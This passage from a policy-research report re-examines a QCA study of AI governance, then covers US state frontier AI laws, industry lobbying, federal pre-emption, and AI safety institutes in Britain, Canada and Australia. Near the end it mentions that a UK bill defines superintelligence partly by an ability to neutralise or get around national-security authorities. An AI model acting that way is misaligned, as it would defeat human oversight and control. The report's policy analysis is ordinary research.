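An earlier step removed risk from the finding. Sun and Chen counted a row as sufficient if its consistency reached 0.8. Only two rows passed, the American and Chinese row at 0.948 and the German and Singaporean row at 0.820. The others are between about 0.52 and 0.67. Both passing rows have high income and strong research, and they differ only in risk. If the outcome follows whether risk is high or low, risk makes no difference, so the software removes it.

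### What happens if China's score changes

China has the study's highest score for decentralisation, 0.97, which may seem surprising because Chinese ministries can impose AI rules without a new statute. Sun and Chen justify the score by describing a tradition of local experiments in economic policy that has carried over to AI: Shanghai issued the first provincial AI regulation in 2022, Shenzhen introduced its own measures in 2023, and Beijing launched an action plan in 2024. They also cite a national plan that gives the market the leading role in deciding how AI develops.

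Another researcher could put more weight on China's national rules for algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, which companies must follow wherever they are based. That researcher might score China at 0.20, close to the 0.18 that Sun and Chen give India and Singapore. The 0.20 is a hypothetical score, used here to test how much depends on one judgement.

That single change lowers consistency to 2.31 ÷ 3.38 = 0.683. Coverage barely changes, from 0.774 to 0.773, because China's lower score reduces both the numerator and the denominator.

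The two rows that support the finding also fall below 0.8. China's membership is 0.53 in the first row and 0.47 in the second, so both rows lose most of China's contribution.

| Row | States | Sum of X | Consistency as published | Consistency with China at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, strong research, high risk | United States, China | 2.11 | 2.00 ÷ 2.11 = 0.948 | 1.67 ÷ 2.11 = 0.791 |
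| High income, strong research, low risk | Germany, Singapore | 2.05 | 1.68 ÷ 2.05 = 0.820 | 1.41 ÷ 2.05 = 0.688 |

No combination would then count as sufficient for decentralised governance. The first row fails only narrowly, and if China were scored 0.30, it would pass again at 0.839. The second would still fail, at 0.737. The finding would then rest on a single row with two states, one of which contradicts it.

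The main finding's consistency drops below 0.8 if China scores less than about 0.59 for decentralisation. A score just below that would still class China as a mostly decentralised state.

Leaving China out lowers overall consistency less than rescoring it does. If the other scores stay the same, consistency is 2.11 ÷ 2.58 = 0.818. But the row with Germany and Singapore falls to 0.766, so again only the high-risk row passes, and the United States is now its only member.

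Sun and Chen's other findings are more robust. They report that weak research capacity leads to centralised governance when a state also has high income or high ethical risk, and this association does not depend on calling China decentralised. Scoring China at 0.20 raises the consistency of the combination with high income from 0.859 to 0.905, and of the combination with high ethical risk from 0.898 to 0.973.

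But the new score would also make the German and Singaporean row pass the study's tests as sufficient for *centralised* governance, with a consistency of 0.888, even though Germany's own score still makes it decentralised. China's membership in the row is 0.47, just short of belonging to it, but that is enough to make the row pass.

### Sun and Chen's own robustness check

Sun and Chen tested their results by raising the consistency threshold from 0.8 to 0.85. The findings on centralised governance stayed the same. The finding on decentralised governance changed because the row for Germany and Singapore, with a consistency of 0.820, no longer passed. The remaining combination was high income, strong research and high ethical risk, which had a consistency of 0.948 but a coverage of only 0.532.

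They concluded that the combination of high income and strong research is "not robust" but that both conditions are still important. They acknowledged that their sample is small and that they could not measure risk very accurately. The check was worth doing, and they reported an unwelcome result openly. But it changed a cut-off and none of the scores, so it could not show how much the finding depends on China's score of 0.97.

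A second rule in the study should probably have excluded the same row from the start. Fuzzy sets have a peculiar weakness. A state with middling scores can count as evidence for an outcome and for its opposite at once. *Set analysis* (2024), a chapter in a book on QCA, explains that researchers use a stricter measure, the proportional reduction in inconsistency (PRI), to deal with spurious results of this kind. PRI subtracts the shared evidence from both parts of the fraction:

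PRI = (Σ min(X, Y) − Σ min(X, Y, 1 − Y)) ÷ (Σ X − Σ min(X, Y, 1 − Y))

For the row containing Germany and Singapore, the shared evidence adds up to 1.01, so PRI is (1.68 − 1.01) ÷ (2.05 − 1.01) = 0.644. This is less than 0.01 below the minimum of 0.65 that Sun and Chen set. Such a small gap tells us little about Germany or Singapore, but Sun and Chen's broader finding depends on including that row. If they applied their own rules strictly, they would get the narrower result from the robustness check.

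### Three problems with the measures

Even if no one disputed the scores, three features of the measures would limit what the study can show. The first concerns income, which Sun and Chen report as a necessary condition for decentralised governance. In a test of necessity, consistency is Σ min(X, Y) ÷ Σ Y and coverage is Σ min(X, Y) ÷ Σ X, the reverse of the formulas for sufficiency. Income has a consistency of 0.964, above their threshold of 0.9, and a coverage of 0.543, just above their minimum of 0.5.

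Seven of the eight states are in the high-income set, so high income would look close to necessary for almost anything they did. Its consistency is 0.848 even for centralised governance, the opposite outcome. Having a national flag would have a consistency of 1 as a necessary condition, and a coverage of 0.47 (3.76 ÷ 8), because all eight states would score 1 on it.

Another statistic, the *relevance of necessity*, detects this because it is low when nearly every case has the condition. It equals Σ(1 − X) ÷ Σ(1 − min(X, Y)), which for income is about 1.33 ÷ 4.38 = 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tutorial *Necessary and sufficient conditions in QCA using R* shows the same pattern in a dataset on the survival of democracy, where literacy is highly consistent but not very relevant because many countries score close to 1 on it. Sun and Chen's study has only one state, India, that could show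 what happens without high income, which is too few to support a conclusion.

The second problem is that the measure of research capacity overlaps with the measure of the outcome, decentralisation. The decentralisation score is based partly on counts of open models, open datasets and developer communities, and the research score is based partly on counts of AI systems. If a country's laboratories release a hundred new open models, its research score may rise because it has developed more systems, and its decentralisation score will rise because the models are open, even though no ministry has given up any power. The two scores are therefore linked partly because of how they are measured.

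This may matter for China, whose companies release many open models. The published tables give only one combined outcome value per state, so readers cannot tell how much of China's score comes from local policies and how much from open models. Publishing the separate indicators would let someone rerun the analysis without the open models.

Third, the number of incidents a government reports depends on how well it looks for them. A state with a reporting duty and a staffed office will record more incidents than one with neither, even if the same things go wrong in both. Sun and Chen recognise that this part of their measure is relatively subjective because governments report on themselves.

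Counting reported incidents could lead a study of adoption to reverse cause and effect. If Australia passes its planned duty to report AI incidents, its count will probably go up. A researcher who then compared countries might conclude that frequent incidents had led Australia to regulate, when the regulation had led to more reports. The study would need incident data from before each country's decision, taken from a source that covers all countries in the same way.

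### Whether the method is to blame

Some critics see such fragility as a fault of fuzzy-set QCA itself. *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground* (Krogslund, Choi and Poertner, 2015) re-ran three published studies thousands of times with slightly different settings. In one of them, on welfare spending in South Korea, moving the crossover points by up to 2.5 per cent more than doubled the number of different solutions.

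When a variable made of random numbers was added to the Korean study, it appeared in a "sufficient" combination in 75.2 per cent of 1,000 simulations. Finding a plausible condition in such a combination is therefore weak evidence that it affects the outcome.

These simulations test results somewhat more harshly than researchers normally do, because they include consistency thresholds that few researchers would accept. In the Korean study, some results changed at thresholds of around 0.4. China's case is a milder test because it keeps Sun and Chen's thresholds, but it supports the same conclusion.

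Defenders of QCA think its sensitivity to single cases can be a strength. As Nicòtina and Bonifati (2025) report in *Beyond the Surface*, these defenders argue that every case matters and that a case that doesn't fit the pattern can lead to a new explanation. Sun and Chen use Singapore in this way. Singapore has high income and fairly strong research but centralised governance, which they attribute to its tradition of state planning and a wish to balance innovation with the public interest. This is a reasonable use of the method as long as the explanation isn't treated as a tested result, since the case that suggested it cannot also confirm it.

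### Scoring the conditions for adoption

A researcher using QCA to study institutes and binding rules would face the same choices with less data to base them on. These choices can greatly affect the result, as with diplomatic exposure, a natural condition for the foreign-influence explanation. A researcher could count a jurisdiction as exposed if it attended the Bletchley summit, if it hosted one of the four summits held so far, or if it belongs to the international network of institutes. The table shows yes-or-no scores on each test for the fifteen jurisdictions, ten of which have an institute.

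| Meaning of "exposed" | Jurisdictions exposed | Of these, with an institute | Consistency as sufficient | Consistency as necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended Bletchley | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Hosted a summit | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Belongs to the network | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Exposure looks necessary but not sufficient when measured by attendance, sufficient but not necessary when measured by hosting, and nearly both when measured by network membership. All three results are misleading. Every state except Vietnam attended, so attendance barely distinguishes the cases, which is also the problem with income in Sun and Chen's study. Hosting may not explain India's institute, which India announced before its role as host was public. Network membership overlaps with the outcome, because countries joined partly because they had an institute. A better measure might count the meetings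 on AI testing that a state's officials attended before the government first proposed an institute.

A state's score for domestic capacity depends heavily on when it is measured. A measure of expert staff would score Britain near 0 in April 2023 and much higher a few months later. But the later score would include people the taskforce had already hired, so it would use the institute's early growth to explain why the institute exists. Capacity therefore needs a score from before the decision. The measure also needs to fit the claim. If the claim is about how quickly a government can recruit, salaries and nearby AI companies are better evidence than the number of experts already in the ministry.

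Capacity to build an institute and capacity to enforce a law should have separate scores. Nicòtina and Bonifati describe Andreas Corcaci's study of how EU countries carry out environmental and social law, which treated administrative capacity separately from enforcement pressure, technical help and the legitimacy of institutions. Corcaci found two routes to compliance that a single score for "good government" would have hidden. One combined strong capacity with sanctions, and the other combined outside support with legitimacy.

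Industry strength raises a similar question, because a large industry does not always oppose a law, as the South Korean case showed. A study of ride-hailing rules in 25 Chinese cities, which Nicòtina and Bonifati also describe, scored the taxi industry's resistance instead of its size. Taxi strikes combined with traffic congestion led to strict rules. A study of AI laws could likewise score size and opposition separately, and look for evidence of companies' opposition in letters and hearings from before the vote.

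The date at which a condition is scored also matters. A single score for French industry across 2022 and 2023 would not show the founding of Mistral, the change that the economic explanation relies on.

### Standards for scoring

As with the outcome, researchers should set their thresholds before they see the results. *Calibration*, a chapter of an online QCA manual, gives an example that shows why this can be hard. In a study of democracy between the world wars, Rihoux and De Meur first counted a country as developed if its national product was above $600 per person. They then lowered the threshold to $550 because Finland, at $590, had landed in the same group as Estonia, at $468. The chapter presents this as a good use of outside knowledge, and it may well be, since the two economies did differ and the data had a natural gap. But a researcher who wanted Finland in the developed group for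 other reasons could have made the same change.

Rutten describes calibration as a dialogue between ideas and evidence, and he advises researchers to update it if the solution makes no sense. That advice is risky in a field with fifteen cases and four plausible explanations, because researchers can easily adjust the scores until a favourite explanation works. A sensible compromise is to publish the first set of thresholds with a date, allow later changes, and report each change with its reason and the result it replaced.

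Conditions, like graded outcomes, need two independent coders, ideally people who do not know what the researchers hope to find. Suppose one coder reads China's provincial regulations and scores China 0.90 for decentralisation, while another reads the national rules and scores it 0.20. The average, 0.55, matches neither reading and would put the consistency of Sun and Chen's main finding at 2.66 ÷ 3.38 = 0.787, just below the threshold. The disagreement is more informative than the average because it shows that the coders define decentralisation differently.

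Publishing the scores lets other people find such problems. Sun and Chen published theirs, and nobody could have recalculated their result without those tables. Krogslund and colleagues had a harder time with the Korean welfare study, which did not state the minimum number of cases for a row to be included, so they had to try several values. Each published score should come with its source document, the document's date, and the raw data before calibration.

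Researchers should report what happens when they change the scores as well as the cut-offs. *A Robustness Test Protocol for Applied QCA* (Oana and Schneider, 2021) describes a procedure that includes sensitivity ranges, which show how far a setting can move before the result changes. The software package *qcaERT* can vary the calibration thresholds, change the consistency cut-off and leave out one case at a time. These tests may not reveal the effect of a disputed score for a single state. China's raw value, for example, is so high that small shifts in the calibration thresholds leave it firmly on the decentralised side. Researchers therefore also need to identify the two or three scores that experts would contest, enter the rival values by hand and report both results.

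## Whether a strong AI industry blocks rules: evidence from US states

A strong AI industry could make binding rules either more or less likely. Companies that employ many people and pay a lot of tax can persuade a government to hold back, as Mistral may have done in France. But a place with many AI companies has more specialists who can help write a law, more voters who have heard of the technology, and firms that would rather follow one clear standard than guess what regulators want. South Korea passed its law partly because companies wanted certainty.

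US states are useful for comparing the two views. They share a president, a Congress and a foreign policy, so foreign pressure can't easily explain why one state regulates AI and another doesn't. There are also fifty of them, compared with the fifteen jurisdictions examined so far.

US states still differ from countries in that Congress can override their laws, which lawyers call *pre-emption*, whereas no foreign parliament can cancel a law in Brazil. States also mostly leave the testing of frontier models to others, so they offer evidence about rules but not about institutes. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Illinois can therefore regulate Californian companies, much as the EU regulates American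 ones.

### Which bills passed in 2025

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank Brookings, covers 386 AI bills from all 50 states and records each bill's status on 20 October 2025. It uses qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to look for combinations of six conditions linked to whether bills passed: income per person, success in reducing poverty, human capital (such as education, patents and high-tech jobs), the business environment, the governor's party and the way the state usually votes. Four conditions or combinations were associated with bills not passing.

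| Went with bills not passing | Suggested reason |
|---|---|
| Weak business environment | Few companies ask for rules or offer expert testimony |
| Low human capital | Legislators have few local experts to consult |
| High income and a Democratic-leaning electorate | Powerful technology companies may slow bills down |
| Democratic governor and a Republican-leaning electorate | Republican legislators deny the governor a victory |

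Only the left column comes from the analysis. None of the six conditions measures lobbying, expert testimony or the presence of AI developers. The business measure covers things like local banks, foreign investment and entrepreneurship, so a state could score well on it without having any AI companies. Denford and colleagues present the point about powerful technology companies as speculation ("we speculate").

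They also suggest that bills stall in rich states because these states introduce too many of them. The team's January study for Brookings found that the states most active in introducing AI bills were Democratic-leaning states with young populations and high-income states with Democratic governors. California, New York and Illinois belonged to both groups. A legislature with too many bills could leave many of them unfinished even if no company had lobbied against them.

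Most bills counted as "not passed" were still pending. In Denford and colleagues' "responsible governance" category, 44 of 114 bills had passed, 64 were pending and 6 had failed. In the transparency and trust category, 80 per cent were pending and 15.5 per cent had passed. New York's frontier AI law would count as not passed, because the governor did not sign it until that December.

Responsible governance was the only category in which bills often passed. The researchers suspect that these bills met little ideological resistance because they mainly set up structures for the government's own work. The bills also cost AI companies very little, so the economic explanation would predict the same result.

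Neither Brookings article gives consistency scores in its text. Both describe the strength of their results by coverage, which can mislead on its own. Suppose that 25 states pass few AI bills, 30 have a weak business environment and 20 are in both groups. A weak business environment would then have a coverage of 0.80 (20 ÷ 25) but a consistency of only 0.67 (20 ÷ 30), below the 0.8 that Sun and Chen required.

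The missing scores matter because the four findings can't be strict rules. California has a high income and a Democratic-leaning electorate, yet its governor signed a frontier AI law three weeks before the study's cut-off date. This doesn't refute the study, because a state can pass one important law and still pass few of its bills. But the study, like the international counts of AI laws, provides little evidence about safety rules in particular.

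Most of the bills are not safety rules in the narrow sense. The largest group of proposals in 2025 concerned sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* also counted 22 bills on government use of AI, 13 on employment and 12 on health. Counts of all state AI bills vary by source. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, found 1,134 in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

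### Adoption and votes from 2018 to 2022

The political scientist Srinivas Parinandi and three colleagues studied an earlier period in *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation*. They found 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They used logistic regression to estimate how each of fifteen factors changed the odds of adoption. Each observation was one state in one year, and in the main version a state left the data after its first AI law. The table shows five of the factors, with the coefficients converted into odds.

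| Factor | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds of adoption multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| State unemployment one point higher | −1.04 (0.51) | 0.35 |
| National inflation one point higher | −2.51 (0.61) | 0.08 |
| State's share of the US economy one point higher | 0.30 (0.16) | 1.35 |
| Democrats control the whole state government | 2.19 (1.23) | 8.9 |
| A neighbouring state has adopted | 0.86 (0.94) | 2.4 |

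The estimate for Democratic control is very large but also very uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 100 times the odds, so the result is consistent with no effect. With fifteen factors and at most 27 laws, the model has fewer than two laws per factor.

Parinandi and colleagues put more weight on unemployment and inflation. They suggest that legislators avoid AI laws in hard times because voters see the technology as a threat to jobs. They may be right, but they use the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so it can help explain when states acted but not which ones did. The pandemic could also explain the unemployment result, because in 2020 it put millions of people out of work and cut short many legislative sessions.

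The model has no measure of the AI industry. Its closest variable is a state's share of the national economy, and states with larger shares were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws. This counts a little against the claim that industry blocks legislation, since California has both the largest state economy and the centre of the American AI industry. But companies would welcome some of these laws. Utah's, for example, created a partnership between universities and businesses to develop AI.

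Large states also tend to have legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, which may help them write technical laws whatever their industries want. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, counted AI bills in 43 states in 2023 and 2024 and found high numbers in California, New York and Massachusetts, which have some of the most professional legislatures. Virginia was an exception, ranking 33rd for professionalism but fifth for AI bills. Parinandi and colleagues found that professionalism had no clear effect on whether states adopted a law.

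The study found a clearer party difference in how individual legislators voted. Across 1,710 votes on bills that protected consumers from AI, the predicted probability of a yes vote was 99.8 per cent for Democrats and 84 per cent for Republicans, with other factors held constant. Most Republicans therefore still voted for these bills. On other AI bills, most of which promoted economic growth, party made no clear difference.

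However, voting records are a poor measure of industry's power. If a company persuades a committee chair to shelve a bill, the bill never reaches a final vote and is missing from the data. In an interview in *Making AI policy* (Grossmann 2025), Parinandi said he thought consumer groups had pushed for the protective laws and large technology companies for the growth-oriented ones. This was his impression, not a result from the regression. He also called the study "already dated" because it ended in 2022.

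### California's two attempts

The frontier AI laws offer better evidence, because they impose duties on the leading developers themselves. California's legislature passed two such bills within about a year. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second.

| Bill | Outcome | Independent audits | Deadline for reporting incidents | Highest fine |
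|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Every year | 72 hours | A share of training costs |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | None | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | No annual audit | 72 hours | $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | Every year from 2028 | 72 hours | $3 million |

SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic asked for amendments instead. In August 2024 legislators dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, two changes Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI remained opposed. Newsom vetoed the bill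 the next month, after companies had succeeded in weakening it.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the size threshold had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. He may have accepted a threshold for SB 53 because its duties were lighter, but in that case how heavy the duties were mattered more than the threshold.

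SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The state's AI industry was at least as strong in 2025 as in 2024, so its strength alone can't explain why the 2024 bill failed and SB 53 passed. SB 53's lighter duties are a more plausible reason.

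After vetoing the first bill, Newsom asked a group of experts, including researchers from Stanford and Berkeley, to advise on frontier AI, and SB 53 followed many of their recommendations. California could find such experts easily because it is a centre of AI research. This concentration of talent made the first bill controversial, but it may also have helped the state write SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

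In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a stricter bill than California's SB 53. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it. The final version dropped the prohibition, cut the highest fine to $3 million and borrowed heavily from SB 53.

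Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that legislators were seeking a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". In April, OpenAI's representative had told a Senate committee that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could lead with matching laws.

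OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Senate passed it 52 to 5, with only Republicans opposed, and the House passed it unanimously. So little opposition is surprising because AI votes in state legislatures had been growing more partisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) likewise describes early AI policymaking as bipartisan only in appearance. Legislators of either party have little reason to fight a bill that the main developers support.

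The audits are the best evidence that Illinois did more than enact what companies wanted. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, but legislators kept the audits. They could easily have left them out, since the official summary of a separate bill with the same title, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, mentions none. But the industry was divided, and Anthropic celebrated the audit requirement when the bill passed, according to WAND's *AI regulation*.

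The audits are also limited. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told WTOP News that an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass the audit and still release a risky model.

Developers also got time to prepare, because most of the duties, including the audits, start on 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a secondary source, says the start was delayed from 2027 because of negotiations with a state agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI. Drafts and correspondence would show who asked for the delay.

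The best-known frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are all based in California. Most of the cost of a frontier AI law in Illinois or New York therefore falls on another state's companies, and under the economic explanation, this is when governments are expected to regulate. California is a harder test of that explanation because its law applies to companies based there, and that law has the longest reporting deadline and the lowest maximum fine of the three states' laws.

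### Federal attempts to override state laws

Technology companies that can't stop a state law can ask Congress to override it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

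The order did not stop the three frontier laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed in July. But GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the retreat of several other states to the order, naming Colorado, Utah and Texas. Texas is a doubtful example, because its governor had signed a narrowed AI law six months before the order.

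In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator and former Google manager, proposed a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Utah has no leading frontier developer, so local industry probably didn't stop the bill, although national companies could have lobbied the White House.

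The federal letter may have worked because Republicans control Utah's legislature. Democratic legislators in California, New York and Illinois had less reason to please a Republican president. The effects of party and industry are hard to separate because the states with the most AI companies are often Democratic. Republican voters don't seem to have minded Fiefia's bill much, since he beat an incumbent in a Senate primary in June with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

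Colorado, a Democratic state, also weakened its AI rules. Its 2024 law put duties on companies that develop or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. In 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure is one possible reason. Another is that the original law would have affected thousands of Colorado employers, banks and insurers, while a frontier AI law affects a handful of large developers.

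Pre-emption may also have encouraged states to copy each other. The main argument for overriding state laws is that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules, and that argument weakens if the states with the largest markets use the same definitions. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states have about 20 per cent of the American population but 40 per cent of the country's AI market, according to WTOP News. Parinandi and colleagues found no clear sign that states had followed their neighbours before 2023, but the frontier laws did spread from one state to another.

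In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would turn much of the states' template into federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would in return preempt state AI laws for three years. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. All three state laws require transparency and incident reports, but only Illinois requires annual audits. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues.

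### Passing a law or deciding what it says

The AI industry seems to have more influence on what frontier laws contain than on whether they pass. California and New York both enacted laws after removing the provisions that developers disliked most. Illinois added audits, but only after two of the largest developers had accepted the general approach. Industry opposition does seem to have contributed to one failure, the veto of California's SB 1047, but California passed a lighter law a year later.

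Four bills in three states are too few to establish this as a general rule, and they are not a fair sample. SB 1047 is well known because it reached the governor's desk. A bill that dies in committee after a call from a company's lobbyist attracts much less attention, so a study of well-known bills would miss the cases in which industry was most successful.

If developers weaken a bill until it requires only what they already do, they have in effect blocked the stricter version, even if a law passes. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements, according to Mondaq. A company that can do that so quickly probably does not expect compliance to be expensive. But the law, unlike a voluntary framework, makes it harder for the company to abandon those practices later.

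A better study would start from every frontier AI bill that state legislators have introduced since 2023, including those that never received a vote. It would measure the industry's strength by how many people AI developers employ in each state, and record what each company asked for. If a strong industry blocks rules, similar bills should fail more often in states with many AI jobs. If it mainly shapes them, bills should pass about as often in those states as elsewhere, but change more toward what the companies requested. Researchers would also need to check that a change resulted from a company's request, since a governor or an expert panel may have wanted the same thing.

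Two tests may come in 2027. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to bring back his bill in Utah. If the White House stops objecting and the bill passes, federal pressure probably defeated it the first time. Developers will also have to decide whether to support a federal law that lets states set stricter rules than its own. If the companies that backed SB 315 oppose such a law, they probably valued a uniform standard more than strict rules.

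## Whether institutes replace laws or prepare them

California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws without founding their own testing institutes. Britain, Canada and Australia each have an institute but no binding rule for frontier AI, although all three governments have proposed or promised binding AI rules.

Whether this is a coincidence matters to campaigners who want both an institute and a law. If an institute makes a law less likely, asking for the institute first may harm their cause. If it makes a good law more likely, three or four years without a law may be acceptable.

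### Three views of the link

According to the replacement view, an institute lets a government show that it is acting on AI without imposing costs on companies. Critics of Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 come closest to holding this view. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the plan a major reversal. The government had dropped its proposed mandatory guardrails and now argued that existing law, with help from a new A$30 million institute, was sufficient.

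Creating an institute can be politically worthwhile. In a University of Queensland survey, 90 per cent of Australians said they would trust AI more if the country had an institute working to understand its risks. EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) reports this figure, but it is a press release from campaigners who had asked for an institute, so the figure may overstate the institute's appeal.

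Those who think institutes prepare laws argue that good laws need knowledge governments don't yet have. An official who can't tell a good test from a bad one, for example, can hardly enforce a duty to test models for help with biological weapons. Rishi Sunak made a similar argument in 2023 when he refused to rush regulation. Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant technology minister, said the Australian institute would identify future risks so that the government could respond with suitable protections, according to The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*.

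The third view is that governments create institutes for one set of reasons and pass or drop laws for another. Few people argue for this openly, but some critics' own accounts support it. Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, writes that the National AI Plan replaced the guardrails. But he also writes that work on the guardrails "evaporated" when the minister behind them lost his post in May 2025, six months before the government announced the institute.

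More than one of these views can be partly true. An institute might delay a law by five years and still improve it. But the views predict different evidence. If institutes replace laws, we should expect ministers to cite them when declining to legislate, and proposed laws to become weaker once an institute exists. If institutes prepare laws, their findings should appear in bills and in ministers' reasons for proposing them. If institutes and laws have separate causes, the order in which they appear should vary between countries, and decisions about one should seldom mention the other.

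### The most-similar comparison

In a *most-similar comparison*, a researcher chooses cases that are alike in most respects but have different outcomes, then looks for what else differs. Features the cases share cannot explain why their outcomes differ. The philosopher John Stuart Mill described this logic in 1843 as the "method of difference".

Suppose two neighbouring schools have similar pupils, budgets and class sizes, but truancy falls at only one. Money and class size are therefore poor explanations for the difference. If the school where truancy fell had started texting parents on the morning of an absence, the texts are a good possible explanation. But if it got a new head teacher in the same term, the comparison can't show whether the texts or the head teacher made the difference.

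Countries always differ in more than one way, and a condition is even more likely to match the outcome by coincidence with three cases than with fifteen. If a yes-or-no condition varies across three countries, one country must differ from the other two, and by chance it will be the country with the unusual outcome about a third of the time. With six unrelated conditions of this kind, the chance of at least one such match is about 91 per cent (1 − (2/3)⁶).

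Britain, Canada and Australia suit the method about as well as any three countries could, because they share a parliamentary tradition, close ties to the United States and membership of the international network of institutes. But none of them had a binding rule for frontier AI in early December 2026, so there is no difference in that outcome to explain. They do differ in whether the government has committed itself to such a rule, as only Australia's has.

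| | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding proposal | Promised in 2024, never published | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, June 2022 | Mandatory guardrails, September 2024 |
| Institute | 2023 | Announced April 2024, opened that November | Announced November 2025 |
| What stopped the proposal | Worry about the US reaction, then plans for a wider bill | End of the parliamentary session, January 2025 | Change of minister, then a decision to rely on existing law |
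| Early December 2026 | Considering duties to report AI incidents | Wider digital regulator proposed | Law for frontier AI planned for 2027 |

### Britain's missing bill

The bill that Labour had in mind when it took office in July 2024 would have required companies to give their models to the institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Several developers already did this voluntarily, so the bill would have turned an existing practice into a legal duty, which is roughly what the preparation view predicts.

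The bill never appeared, for reasons unrelated to the institute. In early 2025 ministers put it off until the summer because they feared a backlash from the new Trump administration. They then postponed it for at least another year to write a broader bill that would also cover copyright, as Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported.

By December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), drawing on a Politico journalist's reporting, listed three things happening instead: ministers would use the Online Safety Act against some AI harms, they would amend a crime bill to cover child abuse material, and the institute would continue its work. The list is weak evidence that the institute replaced a bill, because it was a journalist's summary and the institute would presumably have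 continued its work either way. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, also contained no AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

Members of Parliament pressed harder for legislation after the summer's break-ins. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, and members of the House of Lords complained that Labour had not delivered the one it promised, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A Labour MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. It defines superintelligence partly by a system's ability to neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible for national security. The government did not support the bill, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without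 that support.

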